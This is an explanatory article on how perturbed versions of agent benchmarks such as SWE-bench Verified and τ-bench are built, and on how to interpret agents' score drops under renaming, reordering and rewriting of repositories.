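# Perturbed Variants of Agent Benchmarks: How They Are Built and What Their Score Drops Show

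## What a perturbed benchmark variant is

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures how well an AI system can use software to do things such as repair a bug, order from a web shop or handle a customer's complaint. The system being tested is an agent, a language model that works on a task over many steps by issuing actions and reading their results. Its score is the pass rate, the share of runs that pass an automatic check. A perturbed variant keeps the task and the check but changes something around them, such as the names in the code, the layout of a web page or the way the customer talks. Researchers run the same agent on both versions and measure how far the pass rate falls. The meaning of that drop depends heavily on what they changed.

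### How an agent benchmark works

A benchmark run needs a model, a harness, an environment for the agent to act on, an instruction and a grader. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software that feeds the model observations and carries out its actions. The grader is the program or model that decides whether the agent succeeded. A task instance is one benchmark problem, with its starting environment, instruction and success test.

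SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of this kind. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. Later, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks for vague issue texts and unfair tests, and 500 of those that passed make up the Verified set (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

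One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites, whose username check wrongly accepts names that end in a line break. The agent gets the text of the bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the human fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two text patterns. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end. Two sets of tests that the agent never sees grade the edit. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and have to pass after the edit. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and have to keep passing.

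Customer service needs a different sort of grader, since a conversation can go many ways. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It must follow a policy document and can read and change the company's database only through tools. A second language model plays the customer. In one retail task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She is in debt, sad and says very little. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants the one that saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should process the return. The grader compares the final database with the single correct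 state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts.

*WebArena* (2023) tests web agents on self-contained websites that hold data imported from real ones, so the pages don't change between tests. According to *SkillWeaver* (2025), another paper on web agents, *WebArena* has 812 automatically graded tasks on five kinds of site: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service, a content manager and a map.

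A pass rate depends on both the model and the harness. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, depending on the harness. The effect has since shrunk but not disappeared. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard figures for Claude 4 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified of 64.8% in a bare command-line harness and 76.8% in one from the software firm EPAM. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores improved significantly after it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026. Comparing a perturbed variant with the canonical version (the task as the benchmark first published it) is therefore worth little unless both runs use the same harness.

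### What may change and what has to stay fixed

Almost anything except the success test is open to alteration. The examples below are invented, mostly around Mei Davis and the Django bug.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Mei Davis asks for the same things in other words |
| Data | The shop's database lists different prices or order numbers |
| Layout | The checkout button sits on the other side of the page |
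| Code form | Django's username check has a new name, or its loops look different |
| Tool schema (the name, description and parameters of a tool) | The return tool's parameter `order_id` becomes `purchase_ref` |
| User behaviour | Mei Davis is talkative, or answers half of each question |

A perturbed variant must keep the original goal and remain solvable, and its grader must still accept exactly the right outcomes. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the blogger ddkang uses "task validity" to mean that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question, and "outcome validity" to mean that the grader's verdict actually indicates success.

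Canonical versions don't always meet these standards themselves. In one WebArena task the correct travel time was 63 minutes, but the grader accepted the answer "45 + 8 minutes". An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, presumably because a correct refusal also leaves the database unchanged. If a perturbation stopped an agent from acting, the agent would still pass those tasks, so the measured drop would understate the damage.

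A variant can keep the same grading rule and still need a new correct answer. Suppose a variant cuts the price of the water bottle to $40. The exchange now saves Mei Davis more than the return does, so it becomes the right action. The grader still compares the final database with the correct one, but the variant's creator has to work out a new correct database, or the grader will fail every agent that reasons properly.

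### Three kinds of change

Some changes preserve all the information the agent needs, such as reordering the fields that a shop's database returns or rephrasing the customer's request. An ideal agent would score the same after these changes, so a drop is evidence that the tested agent relied on something the task didn't require.

Other changes remove or falsify information. If the policy document omits the rule allowing only one return or exchange per order, a sensible agent may promise Mei Davis both. If the return tool has the cancellation tool's description, the agent has to discover the mistake by trial and error. Even an ideal agent could lose points under these changes. A drop reflects both how much the missing information mattered and how badly the agent copes without it, and the pass rate alone can't separate the two.

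Injected faults interrupt the agent's access to information without removing it, for example by making a tool time out or a page fail to load. The agent has to retry or find another way, so a drop in score mostly measures how well it recovers. If the fault is permanent and there is no other way to get the information, the task is impossible and the drop doesn't measure the agent's ability.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups perturbations a little differently. It tests agents separately under infrastructure faults, under environment changes that preserve meaning (reordered fields, other date formats, renamed parameters) and under reworded instructions. The last two belong with the information-preserving changes above, and none of the three covers requests with details left out.

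In practice the boundary can blur, especially for code. A semantics-preserving transformation rewrites a program without changing its observable behaviour. Replacing the name `UsernameValidator` with `C17` everywhere qualifies, but it removes a good clue, for both humans and models, about where the username bug might be. Reporting that a change preserves behaviour therefore doesn't establish which kind of variant it produces, because the change may also remove information.

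The basic method is older than agents. ReCode (2023) altered the descriptions, function names and formatting in short code-generation problems and kept the tests. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates, so that a program could fill in other names and numbers and compute the new answer. Both used single questions with single answers and no environment to act on. The models they tested are long out of date, so their scores are now only of historical interest, but agent researchers still use both methods.

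### Fresh tasks and stricter graders

Two other techniques also produce lower scores on a familiar benchmark, and it's easy to lump them in with perturbation.

The first is to write or collect new tasks. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that their pipeline could keep collecting GitHub issues newer than a model's training data, so the solutions could not have been in it. A post-release task, one created after the tested model's release, gives the same guarantee. But new tasks have no matched originals to compare scores against. Yu and colleagues report that the best system scored 45.89% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set designed to resist contamination (benchmark material in a model's training data), against 78.80% for the best on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gap may come from lost familiarity, but the Pro tasks are also bigger. Their fixes average 107 changed lines over four files,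 while METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives an average of about 17 lines for a sample of Verified fixes. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. The guarantee also doesn't cover models trained after the tasks are published. OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on the 731 public Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which could reflect better models, exposure to the tasks, or both.

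A stricter grader re-scores the agent's existing work on the unchanged task. Yu and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. They had GPT-5 write additional tests aimed at the code that each fix touches and loosen any test that required incidental details of the human fix. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately faulty fixes that still passed the old tests, and further tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) now failed. The ten leading agents lost between 10.8 and 17.2 percentage points, and the average loss over all 30 was 14.56. The leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

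In one of their cases, a Django task requires the code to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The original test used only a string password, so it missed 25 patches that didn't convert other types to strings.

People could disagree about how many of the rejected patches are really wrong. The team inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests still required details specific to the human fix. They corrected those tests; leaving the 53 tasks out instead gives an average drop of 11.22 points. A maintainer might also overlook a failure that occurs only with a numeric password. METR recruited four maintainers, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to judge whether patches that the automatic grader had accepted would be merged.

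The score drop in *SWE-ABS* shows that the old scores were too high. Because *SWE-ABS* did not change the agents' surroundings, the drop does not measure how agents would react to such a change.

### Point drop and relative drop

Papers report score drops in two ways. The point drop is the canonical pass rate minus the perturbed pass rate, in percentage points. The relative drop is the point drop divided by the canonical pass rate.

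If one agent falls from 80% to 70% and another from 20% to 10%, both have a point drop of 10, but the relative drop is 10/80 = 12.5% for the first and 10/20 = 50% for the second. The choice between point drop and relative drop can even reverse which agent appears to have dropped more. Under the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.4% to 58.0% and GPT-4o from 23.2% to 16.8%. Opus lost more points (16.4 against 6.4) but a smaller share of its successes (22% against 28%).

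Absolute and relative score drops can each mislead when used alone. A weak agent has few points to lose, so its absolute drop is small, and its relative drop is unstable, since a fall from 4% to 2% already counts as 50%. Rabanser and colleagues divide the perturbed score by the canonical one. This ratio equals one minus the relative drop, and they cap it at 1, so an agent that does better on the variant gets no credit for it.

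### What a drop can mean

Suppose the variant is an information-preserving one, the harness is the same, and the score still falls. There are at least five explanations.

Memorization, meaning success that depends on having seen the task or its surroundings before, gets the most attention. For its 2026 analysis, OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three models for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified, over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the human fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given little more than the ID of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new text pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. This proves exposure under questioning designed to extract it, but not that ordinary passes depend on it. OpenAI also has some evidence of that dependence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of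 them, the hidden tests need a parameter that the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning the model dated that parameter to around the right Django release. If a model's score depends on this kind of recall, renaming the repository's packages should lower it, but attributing a drop on renamed code to lost recall requires further controls.

A brittle agent, unlike one that has memorized the tasks, has the skill but applies it only when the task is presented in a certain way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". A brittle agent would also struggle with altered versions of brand-new tasks, which it could not have memorized.

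The task may also have become harder for everyone. Meaningless names make code slower to read, and moving a page's controls into menus adds steps where mistakes can happen, so even a skilled person would do worse. This explanation is difficult to rule out without testing people on both versions, and it is especially plausible for changes that preserve information only nominally.

A variant can also contain errors. OpenAI describes a task from pylint, a code checker, whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue text never mentions, so many working fixes fail on the import. A careless renaming script could reproduce that fault across a whole benchmark, and every correct repair would count as a failure. Human reviewers can miss such faults. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions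 of 59.4%, although three developers had reviewed each task before release. The rate for all 500 tasks is surely lower, because the audit covered only suspicious ones. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed".

Finally, scores can differ by chance. An agent that attempts the same τ-bench task twice can pass once and fail once, because both the agent and the simulated user choose their words partly at random. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but its average chance of passing the same task eight times in a row was only about 25%. Chance therefore affected the outcome on more than a third of the tasks. If an agent passes about 60% of the time and runs each of the 50 airline tasks once per version, the difference between its two scores can have a standard deviation of up to √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 10 points, from chance alone. For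 the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the same formula gives about 3 points. A 10-point drop on a small benchmark that was run once may therefore be due entirely to chance.

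## SWE-bench Verified with renamed and reordered repositories

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents' success on SWE-bench Verified depends on recalling the repositories. Its tool, SchrodingerRepo, rewords the issue text, renames the repository's own files, classes and functions, shuffles the order of definitions and rewrites code near the bug. The hidden tests stay the same, and the program, including its bug, should behave as before. The four models tested scored 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower, mostly because of the renaming. The team concludes that strong SWE-bench scores partly reflect memorized surface features of the repositories. That follows only if the renaming kept the models from recalling the repositories and didn't just make the code harder to understand.

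### What the models could recall

Before changing any code, the team checked the models for prior knowledge of the 500 tasks. Human experts split each issue text into small units of meaning and ordered them from broad to specific. The first prompt gave a model only the task's ID and a few of these units, and the model had no access to the repository, the human fix or the tests. The experts compared its answer with the human fix and looked for task-specific content that was not in the prompt. They then either revealed another unit or asked for a more concrete answer, and repeated the process.

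They graded the results by what the model recalled: nothing, the names of the affected files or symbols, the logic of the repair, or concrete content from the patch or the tests. For each model, they found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18% of the tasks, the model produced patch or test content.

The 65% figure is the weaker of the two, because a model can name the right file without ever having seen the task. For example, anyone who knows Django would look for a username bug in the validators file of its login package. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) reports that models given only the issue text named the buggy file with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench. The gap may reflect exposure to the benchmark, but 53% is still high for repositories without that exposure.

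Patch content is harder to guess, unless the fix is one obvious line. But a model that recalls a patch still has to fit it into the code correctly to solve the task. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2 about a task, giving it only the task's ID and part of its title. The task was to stop a login function from querying the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 wrote out the new condition word for word, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. But it put the condition a few lines too early, above the code that looks for the login name under another keyword, such as an email address. Applied as written, the patch would reject every login that passes the name that way.

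### How SchrodingerRepo builds a variant

The tool has four levels of change, which can run separately or together.

At Level 1, a language model reorders and paraphrases the issue text and drops incidental details, such as identifiers that the task doesn't need. A second model checks that every constraint defining the task is still there, and sends the text back for repair if one is missing or weaker. A human engineer then reviews the result.

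Level 2 renames the repository's own classes, functions, module-level variables and imports, along with file and module paths. A program finds these names by parsing the code, and leaves Python keywords, built-in functions and anything from outside libraries unchanged. It splits each name into its component words and replaces each word with another, keeping the original capitalization and underscores. `QuerySet`, Django's class for a collection of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`. "Query" becomes "Ledger" in every other name too, so related names still look related. A random seed determines the replacements, so the team can reproduce a set of names or create a new version of the repository at the start of each run. Creating a new version each time makes it hard for any particular version to end up in training data.

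The files on disk keep their old names, and a translator sits between the agent and the real repository. It puts the new names into file contents, issue text, and error messages before they reach the model. When the agent types a command containing `LedgerSuite`, the new name for `QuerySet`, the translator restores the old name and runs the command on the real files. It changes only the command's arguments and any code embedded in them, not the name of the program being run, such as `grep`. It also records the substitutions that have come up during the run and reverses only those.

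That last rule may make exploration harder than it would be in a repository that really had the new names. For example, an agent that has seen `LedgerSuite` might reasonably guess that there is also a `LedgerManager`. If that name hasn't yet appeared on its screen, the notebook has no entry for it, and searching the real files for it finds nothing. Conversely, unless the translator blocks the search, an agent that types `QuerySet` from memory could get a hit, because the real files still contain that name.

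Level 3 changes the order of definitions within a file. Python runs a file from top to bottom when loading it, but runs a function's body only when something calls the function, so most functions can be in any order. A class, however, has to come after its parent class, and a function has to come after anything its default values or decorators use. The tool builds a graph of these dependencies and picks a random order that satisfies them (a random topological sort). For example, suppose a file defines `Field`, then `CharField`, which inherits from `Field`, then an unrelated function `slugify`. Of the six possible orders, the tool picks one of the three that put `Field` before `CharField`. Ordinary statements between definitions stay where they are, and the tool shuffles definitions only within the stretches between those statements. It treats the methods inside a class the same way.

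At level 4, a separate coding agent rewrites the code most closely tied to the human fix. The new code must look substantially different but behave the same, so the agent must not repair the bug. Unlike in the random rewrites in the next section, a language model chooses the new form.

Levels 3 and 4 modify the working files. Doing this across whole repositories would have cost too much, so the team shuffled only the files that the human fix changes and rewrote only the code regions it changes. Nearly all of the repository keeps its original order and wording, so the results probably understate the effect of a full rewrite. The tool also has to hide these modifications from the agent, because a version history showing which files had just changed would reveal where the bug was.

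At the end of a run, SchrodingerRepo compares the final files with the originals and submits the difference, with names translated back. The submission can include the shuffling and rewriting as well as the agent's edits. The grader then applies the submission to the original repository and runs the usual tests.

### Checks on the variants

For levels 3 and 4, the team ran the official test suite on every candidate variant. They kept a variant only if the tests that passed before still passed and the tests that the fix should make pass still failed. A rewrite that meets this condition can still change behaviour that no test covers, and the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues suggest that there is a lot of untested behaviour. But since the grader uses the same tests, such a change would affect the score only if it misled the agent.

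No such test run covers the renaming, so its validity depends on the translator. Human reviewers also inspected 100 randomly chosen tasks for each level and confirmed that both versions described the same problem and gave equivalent information. With no faults found in 100 tasks, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), or 15 of the 500 tasks. That is too few to explain the drops of 30 or more tasks from renaming, but it is as large as most of the changes at the other levels.

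### Results by level and model

The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that the SWE-bench team describes as a simple loop with a bash shell and no other tools. Each run could take at most 250 actions. The table gives pass rates in percent on all 500 tasks, except for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage.

| Version | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
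| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Level 1, reworded issue | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 | |
| Level 2, new names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 | |
| Level 3, new order | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 | |
| Level 4, rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 | |
| All four levels | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 | 42.3 |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 7.4, 6.4 and 6.0 points. The other levels added nothing to the drop for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and one point for GPT 5.1. Only GPT-5.4-mini lost much more under the full treatment (11.2 points) than under renaming alone. As a share of the original score, the full drop is 8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 19% for GPT 5.1, 24% for GPT-5.4-mini and 25% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

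Rewording the issue barely changed pass rates, but this is not evidence against memorization. A model that has learned how Django fixed its username check can recall that fix from any description of the bug, as long as the rest of the repository is still recognizably Django. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took 33% more actions on the reworded issues, for unclear reasons, while the two GPT models took about as many as before.

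The effects of levels 3 and 4 are small, between 0.8 and 3.4 points, and only three of the six differ significantly from zero in the team's own tests. It is also unclear how many runs the table reflects. The team generated three variants of each task with different seeds and reports averages over the three runs. An average over three runs of 500 tasks should equal a whole number of tasks about a third of the time, but all fifteen pass rates for transformed versions of the 500 tasks do (36.2% is exactly 181). The figures may therefore be single runs, or counts by some majority rule, which would make them noisier than averages. The drop from renaming is consistent enough across models to be credible despite this possible noise, but the differences between levels 3 and 4 are not.

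The canonical scores are also surprisingly low. Vals AI, which runs its own model evaluations, used the same harness and the same 500 tasks and got 73.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and 69.8% for GPT 5.1, about 25 points above the SchrodingerRepo baselines. Its GPT-5.4-mini runs used about 1.76 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, against roughly 67,000 in that model's SchrodingerRepo baseline. Different settings for how long the models reason might explain this. The SchrodingerRepo agents worked briefly, with GPT-5.4-mini averaging 11 actions per task.

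An agent that stops that early has little chance to explore an unfamiliar repository. With more effort, the same agent might lose fewer points to renaming, but these data can't show whether it would. The tested models are also well behind the best, as Vals AI had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in this harness by September 2026.

### More searching for the same fix

The agents worked much harder on the transformed repositories, including on tasks they still solved.

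| Model | Actions per task, canonical → all four levels | Input tokens per task, canonical → all four levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.1 | 20.5 → 33.1 | 178,000 → 466,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 → 19.8 | 66,000 → 234,000 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 → 99.8 | 1.05 million → 3.70 million |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 51.0 → 92.4 | 1.14 million → 2.69 million |

Input tokens grow faster than actions because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step.

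The team sorted the extra actions into navigating, searching, reading, probing (running small pieces of code to see what they do), editing and testing. The first four groups accounted for 83.6% of the extra actions for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 81.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Probing made up 31.4% of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's extra actions but only 3.7% of those of GPT-5.4-mini, which relied on reading and searching text. DeepSeek-v4-Flash also kept more of its pass rate, which the team attributes to its greater tendency to explore. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the study covers four models that differ in many other respects.

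One Django task illustrates the extra work. When a model field has a fixed list of choices, Django automatically creates a method that returns the readable label of the current choice, with a name of the form `get_FOO_display`. The bug was that Django overwrote this method even when the programmer had written their own. In the canonical repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/` and immediately found the two relevant files. It opened the file on fields, saw that Django installed the method unconditionally, and added a check for an existing one.

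In the transformed repository, `django/db/models/fields/` became `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/`, and `get_%s_display` became `render_%s_label`. The agent listed directories and Python files, searched source and test files, and opened the right file. It then read tests and configuration and built a small reproduction of the bug to confirm that it had understood the new names. It took 217 actions, compared with 37 in the original repository, and submitted the same patch.

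In the canonical run, the agent went straight to the right directory because it knew how Django is organized. It may also have remembered this particular fix, but the run can be explained without that. Any experienced Django developer would have started in the same place, and would also have been slower in a renamed and reordered copy. Knowing Django's layout is memorization in the broad sense, but a company that uses Django would want its coding agent to have that knowledge. A score drop caused by losing it is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on new Django bugs, where the knowledge still helps.

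The successful run in this example used 217 of its 250 allowed actions. Some of the lost passes may be runs that were heading toward a correct fix but ran out of actions, particularly for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which averaged almost 100 actions per task.

### The test on post-release tasks

If SchrodingerRepo just makes every task harder, it should also lower scores on tasks that no model can have memorized. To test this, the team applied all four levels to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding recent GitHub issues, and ran GPT-5.4-mini on the original and altered versions. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* dates these tasks to March, April and part of May 2026, and 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 mini and nano, its ‘most capable small models yet’* (2026) reports that the model came out on 17 March. A few tasks may therefore slightly predate the model's release, but this hardly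 matters because OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page gives its knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025.

GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of the tasks in the original repositories and the same share in the transformed ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the transformation doesn't make tasks intrinsically harder, and that the drop on SWE-bench Verified must come from the loss of familiar cues.

But 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost 24% of its successes. If the transformation caused the same proportional loss on every set of tasks, memorized or not, the expected loss here would be four or five tasks. Chance alone could hide a loss that small, because the difference between two single runs can have a standard deviation of up to about 5 points here, or five or six tasks, by the same formula as for the τ-bench airline tasks.

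GPT-5.4-mini solved the same number of tasks in both versions, but it could have lost five to the transformation and gained five others by luck, because agents sometimes solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In the February 2026 results of SWE-rebench (2026), gpt-oss-120b solved 33.3% of tasks in an average run but 47.4% at least once in five runs. The control would be strong evidence if the transformation could only turn successes into failures. In that case, if each of the 19 solved tasks had a 24% risk of failing, the chance of losing none would be about 0.5%. A list of the tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved in each version would help to show whether gains hid losses, and several runs of each version would help more.

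The control is evidence against a uniform loss of 11 points. Such a loss would have removed about 12 of the 19 successes, and chance would not easily hide a drop that large. But it is doubtful that one should expect a uniform loss in points when the starting score is so low.

The low starting score is also a problem because the 19 solved tasks were presumably the easiest, perhaps with bugs that are quick to find under any name. The model solved almost half of SWE-bench Verified, and the harder tasks it solved there may depend much more on finding the right place in a large repository. If so, the transformation could make moderately difficult tasks harder for every model without affecting the score on this control.

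The control's action and token counts are more persuasive than its pass rates. The transformation increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 8% on the new tasks, against 76% on SWE-bench Verified, and its input tokens by 22%, against 255%. These are averages over all 110 tasks, so they don't depend on 19 successes. A change that made all code equally harder to navigate should have raised the counts by similar amounts on both sets of tasks. Within the new tasks, the team also found larger increases in old and widely used repositories, which a model is more likely to have seen in training.

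However, old and widely used repositories also tend to be large, and good names save the most searching in large repositories, so familiarity and size would produce the same pattern. The control also uses new tasks from existing repositories. The model can't have seen the fixes, but it may well have seen earlier versions of the code. If knowing the repository is what helps, as it seems to in the Django example, the control doesn't remove enough of that knowledge to test its effect.

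A cleaner experiment would use post-release issues from the same 12 repositories as SWE-bench, which the benchmark's pipeline can collect. Both sets would then have similar repository sizes and original names of similar quality, and would differ only in how likely the model is to have memorized the fixes. If renaming lowered scores as much on the new Django issues as on the old ones, memorized fixes couldn't be the main explanation for the drop.

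The Gemini run doesn't allow a similar comparison because it lacks scores on the 200 tasks with less leakage. The model lost 14.4 points on the other 300, the largest drop of the four, but we can't tell whether the transformation lowers scores more on leaked tasks or whether this model is just more sensitive to it.

### Are the new names just worse?

The name `LedgerSuite`, which replaces Django's `QuerySet`, would mislead even a programmer who had never seen Django. It suggests accounting software, whereas `QuerySet` suggests a set of results from a database query, which is about right. Even an ideal agent would therefore need to read more code to find out what the class does. Other replacements in the Django example are better. `storage_engine` is a fair description of a package that handles the database, and `render_%s_label` is arguably as clear as the original. The drop from renaming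 could come from the bad names, the loss of familiar ones, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that names matter in their own right. Li and colleagues observe that file names and paths often reveal where a bug is. One of their changes to SWE-bench Verified renames the file that needs the fix, puts a directory with the old name in its place, and adds similar-looking fake files nearby. Another routes imports through a chain of four extra files, and a third moves constants out of the code into data files. With all three changes, the average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.80% to 49.78%, in the same harness that SchrodingerRepo uses. Each change on its own also lowered scores. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to agents having to gather information from more files, without invoking memorization.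 Agents opened 13.24 files per task on average, up from 4.77. Any change that removes useful clues to a bug's location would therefore be expected to increase searching and lower scores, whether or not the agent had seen the repository before.

Chen and colleagues also tried their tool on 144 questions about the code in three repositories (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink). The questions come from Peng, Shi and colleagues' *SWE-QA* (2025), a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a reference and grades it for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 under all four levels, and by 3.95 points with renaming alone. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell only from 72.97 to 72.42, but the model took 43% more actions.

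None of these three repositories is among the 12 in SWE-bench, so GPT-5.4-mini can't have lost those points by failing to recall SWE-bench fixes. It may still have known the repositories from other training data, but misleading names or small errors in translating the answers back for the grader would explain the loss equally well.

Counting the names that agents write would be a more direct way to look for memory. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an experiment that renames 5, 10 or all 19 of a set of symbols in a library. For each renamed symbol, the researchers record whether the agent wrote the new name, the original, both, or one it made up. They record names because heavily renamed code often fails to load, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. An agent that keeps writing the original name is falling back on its training, while one that makes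 up a name has lost track of the new one. SchrodingerRepo's translator already reads every command an agent types, so it could easily count names too. If agents often typed `QuerySet` in a repository that had only shown them `LedgerSuite`, that would be much better evidence of memory than a lower pass rate.

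## SWE-bench tasks with randomly rewritten code

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the names of files, classes and functions but rewrote the code without changing what it does. Their program turned loops into longer equivalents, flipped conditions and added lines that do nothing. The average pass rate fell by about 2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 to 14.4 points when Chen and colleagues renamed whole repositories and applied their other changes. An effect this small is hard to distinguish from chance, so the team ran each agent 20 times on both versions of every task.

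### The fourteen transformations

The team wrote 14 semantics-preserving transformations for Python code. Some resemble the ordinary tidying that programmers do, and others are deliberately unnatural.

| Group | Transformations |
| --- | --- |
| Rewritten control flow and expressions | Swap the `if` and `else` branches and negate the condition; split `if A and B` into two nested `if` statements; write `a < b` as `b > a`; put `not not` before a condition; swap the operands of an addition or multiplication; turn a `for` loop into a `while True` loop; unroll one round of a `while` loop; split a string into two joined pieces |
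| Renamed local variables | Replace a variable's name with a synonym or, if none fits, five random letters |
| Dead or redundant code | Wrap a block in an `if` that is always true; wrap a block in a `try` that passes every error on; insert a block that never runs |
| Decoys | Assign a phrase from the issue text to a variable that nothing uses; add a method that has a name from the issue text and does nothing |

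A common way to find bugs is to search the repository for words from the issue. The decoys interfere with this because they look like any other match in the search results.

Suppose an issue complains that some users wrongly see the message "account disabled", and the repository contains this function (an invented example):

```python
def find_user(users, name):
    for user in users:
        if user.active and user.name == name:
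            return user
    return None
```

With a rewritten loop, a split condition and a decoy, it could become:

```python
def find_user(users, name):
    marker = "account disabled"
    it_x7f = iter(users)
    while True:
        try:
            user = next(it_x7f)
        except StopIteration:
            break
        if user.active:
            if user.name == name:
                return user
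    return None
```

Both versions return the first active user with the given name, or `None` if there isn't one. But a search for "account disabled" now also finds this function, even though it doesn't produce that message.

Safe rewriting rules are harder to write for a whole repository than for a short function. Swapping the two sides of `a + b` is harmless for numbers but not for strings, and Python code often doesn't state the types. The tool tries to infer the types of both sides and leaves the line alone if it can't. It also doesn't add variables to functions that inspect their own list of variables.

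The published rules may still have gaps. The comparison rule excludes chains such as `a < b < c`, but it seems to let the tool change `next(it) < next(it)` to `next(it) > next(it)`. Python evaluates the left side first, so the new line tests whether the first value is greater than the second, rather than less.

### Checking that behaviour stays the same

The team checked the 14 transformations on three SWE-bench projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics, 12,994 tests), sqlfluff (a checker for database queries, 10,060 tests) and xarray (labelled arrays of data, 19,917 tests). They applied each transformation separately, at every possible place, and ran each project's full test suite. No test's outcome changed.

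The team did not repeat this check on the variants that the agents received. It argues that a chain of semantics-preserving steps also preserves semantics. That is true if each step is safe on any code, including code that an earlier step has altered, but the tests covered only unaltered code from three projects. The agents also worked on other projects, such as the automation tool Ansible and the web browser qutebrowser. Mahmud and colleagues point out that one variant can change thousands of places, so a rule that fails in rare cases will be applied to such a case. Running each repository's existing tests on every variant would have caught many such errors.

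### How the sampler builds a variant

For each variant, a program called the random variant sampler picks three of the 14 transformations at random. For each transformation, it draws a random probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability, so one variant may change a handful of files and another nearly all of them. Within each included file, it rewrites a random 70% of the places where the transformation fits. If one of the three transformations is a decoy, it also picks up to five random keywords from a list that a language model extracted from the issue text.

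The sampler never changes test files, and it always includes the files that the human fix changes. Without the second rule, a drawn probability of 5% would leave the file containing the bug unchanged 19 times out of 20, and the variant would mostly test the effect of changes in files that the agent may never open. The sampler selects a median of about 7% of source lines per task, not counting inserted lines.

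Two of the 14 transformations are decoys, so about 40% of variants contain at least one (1 − 220/364). Only about one variant in five renames local variables. The familiar parts of a repository therefore remain in almost every variant, and an agent that knows Django can still go straight to `QuerySet`. This may be why the drops are smaller than in SchrodingerRepo.

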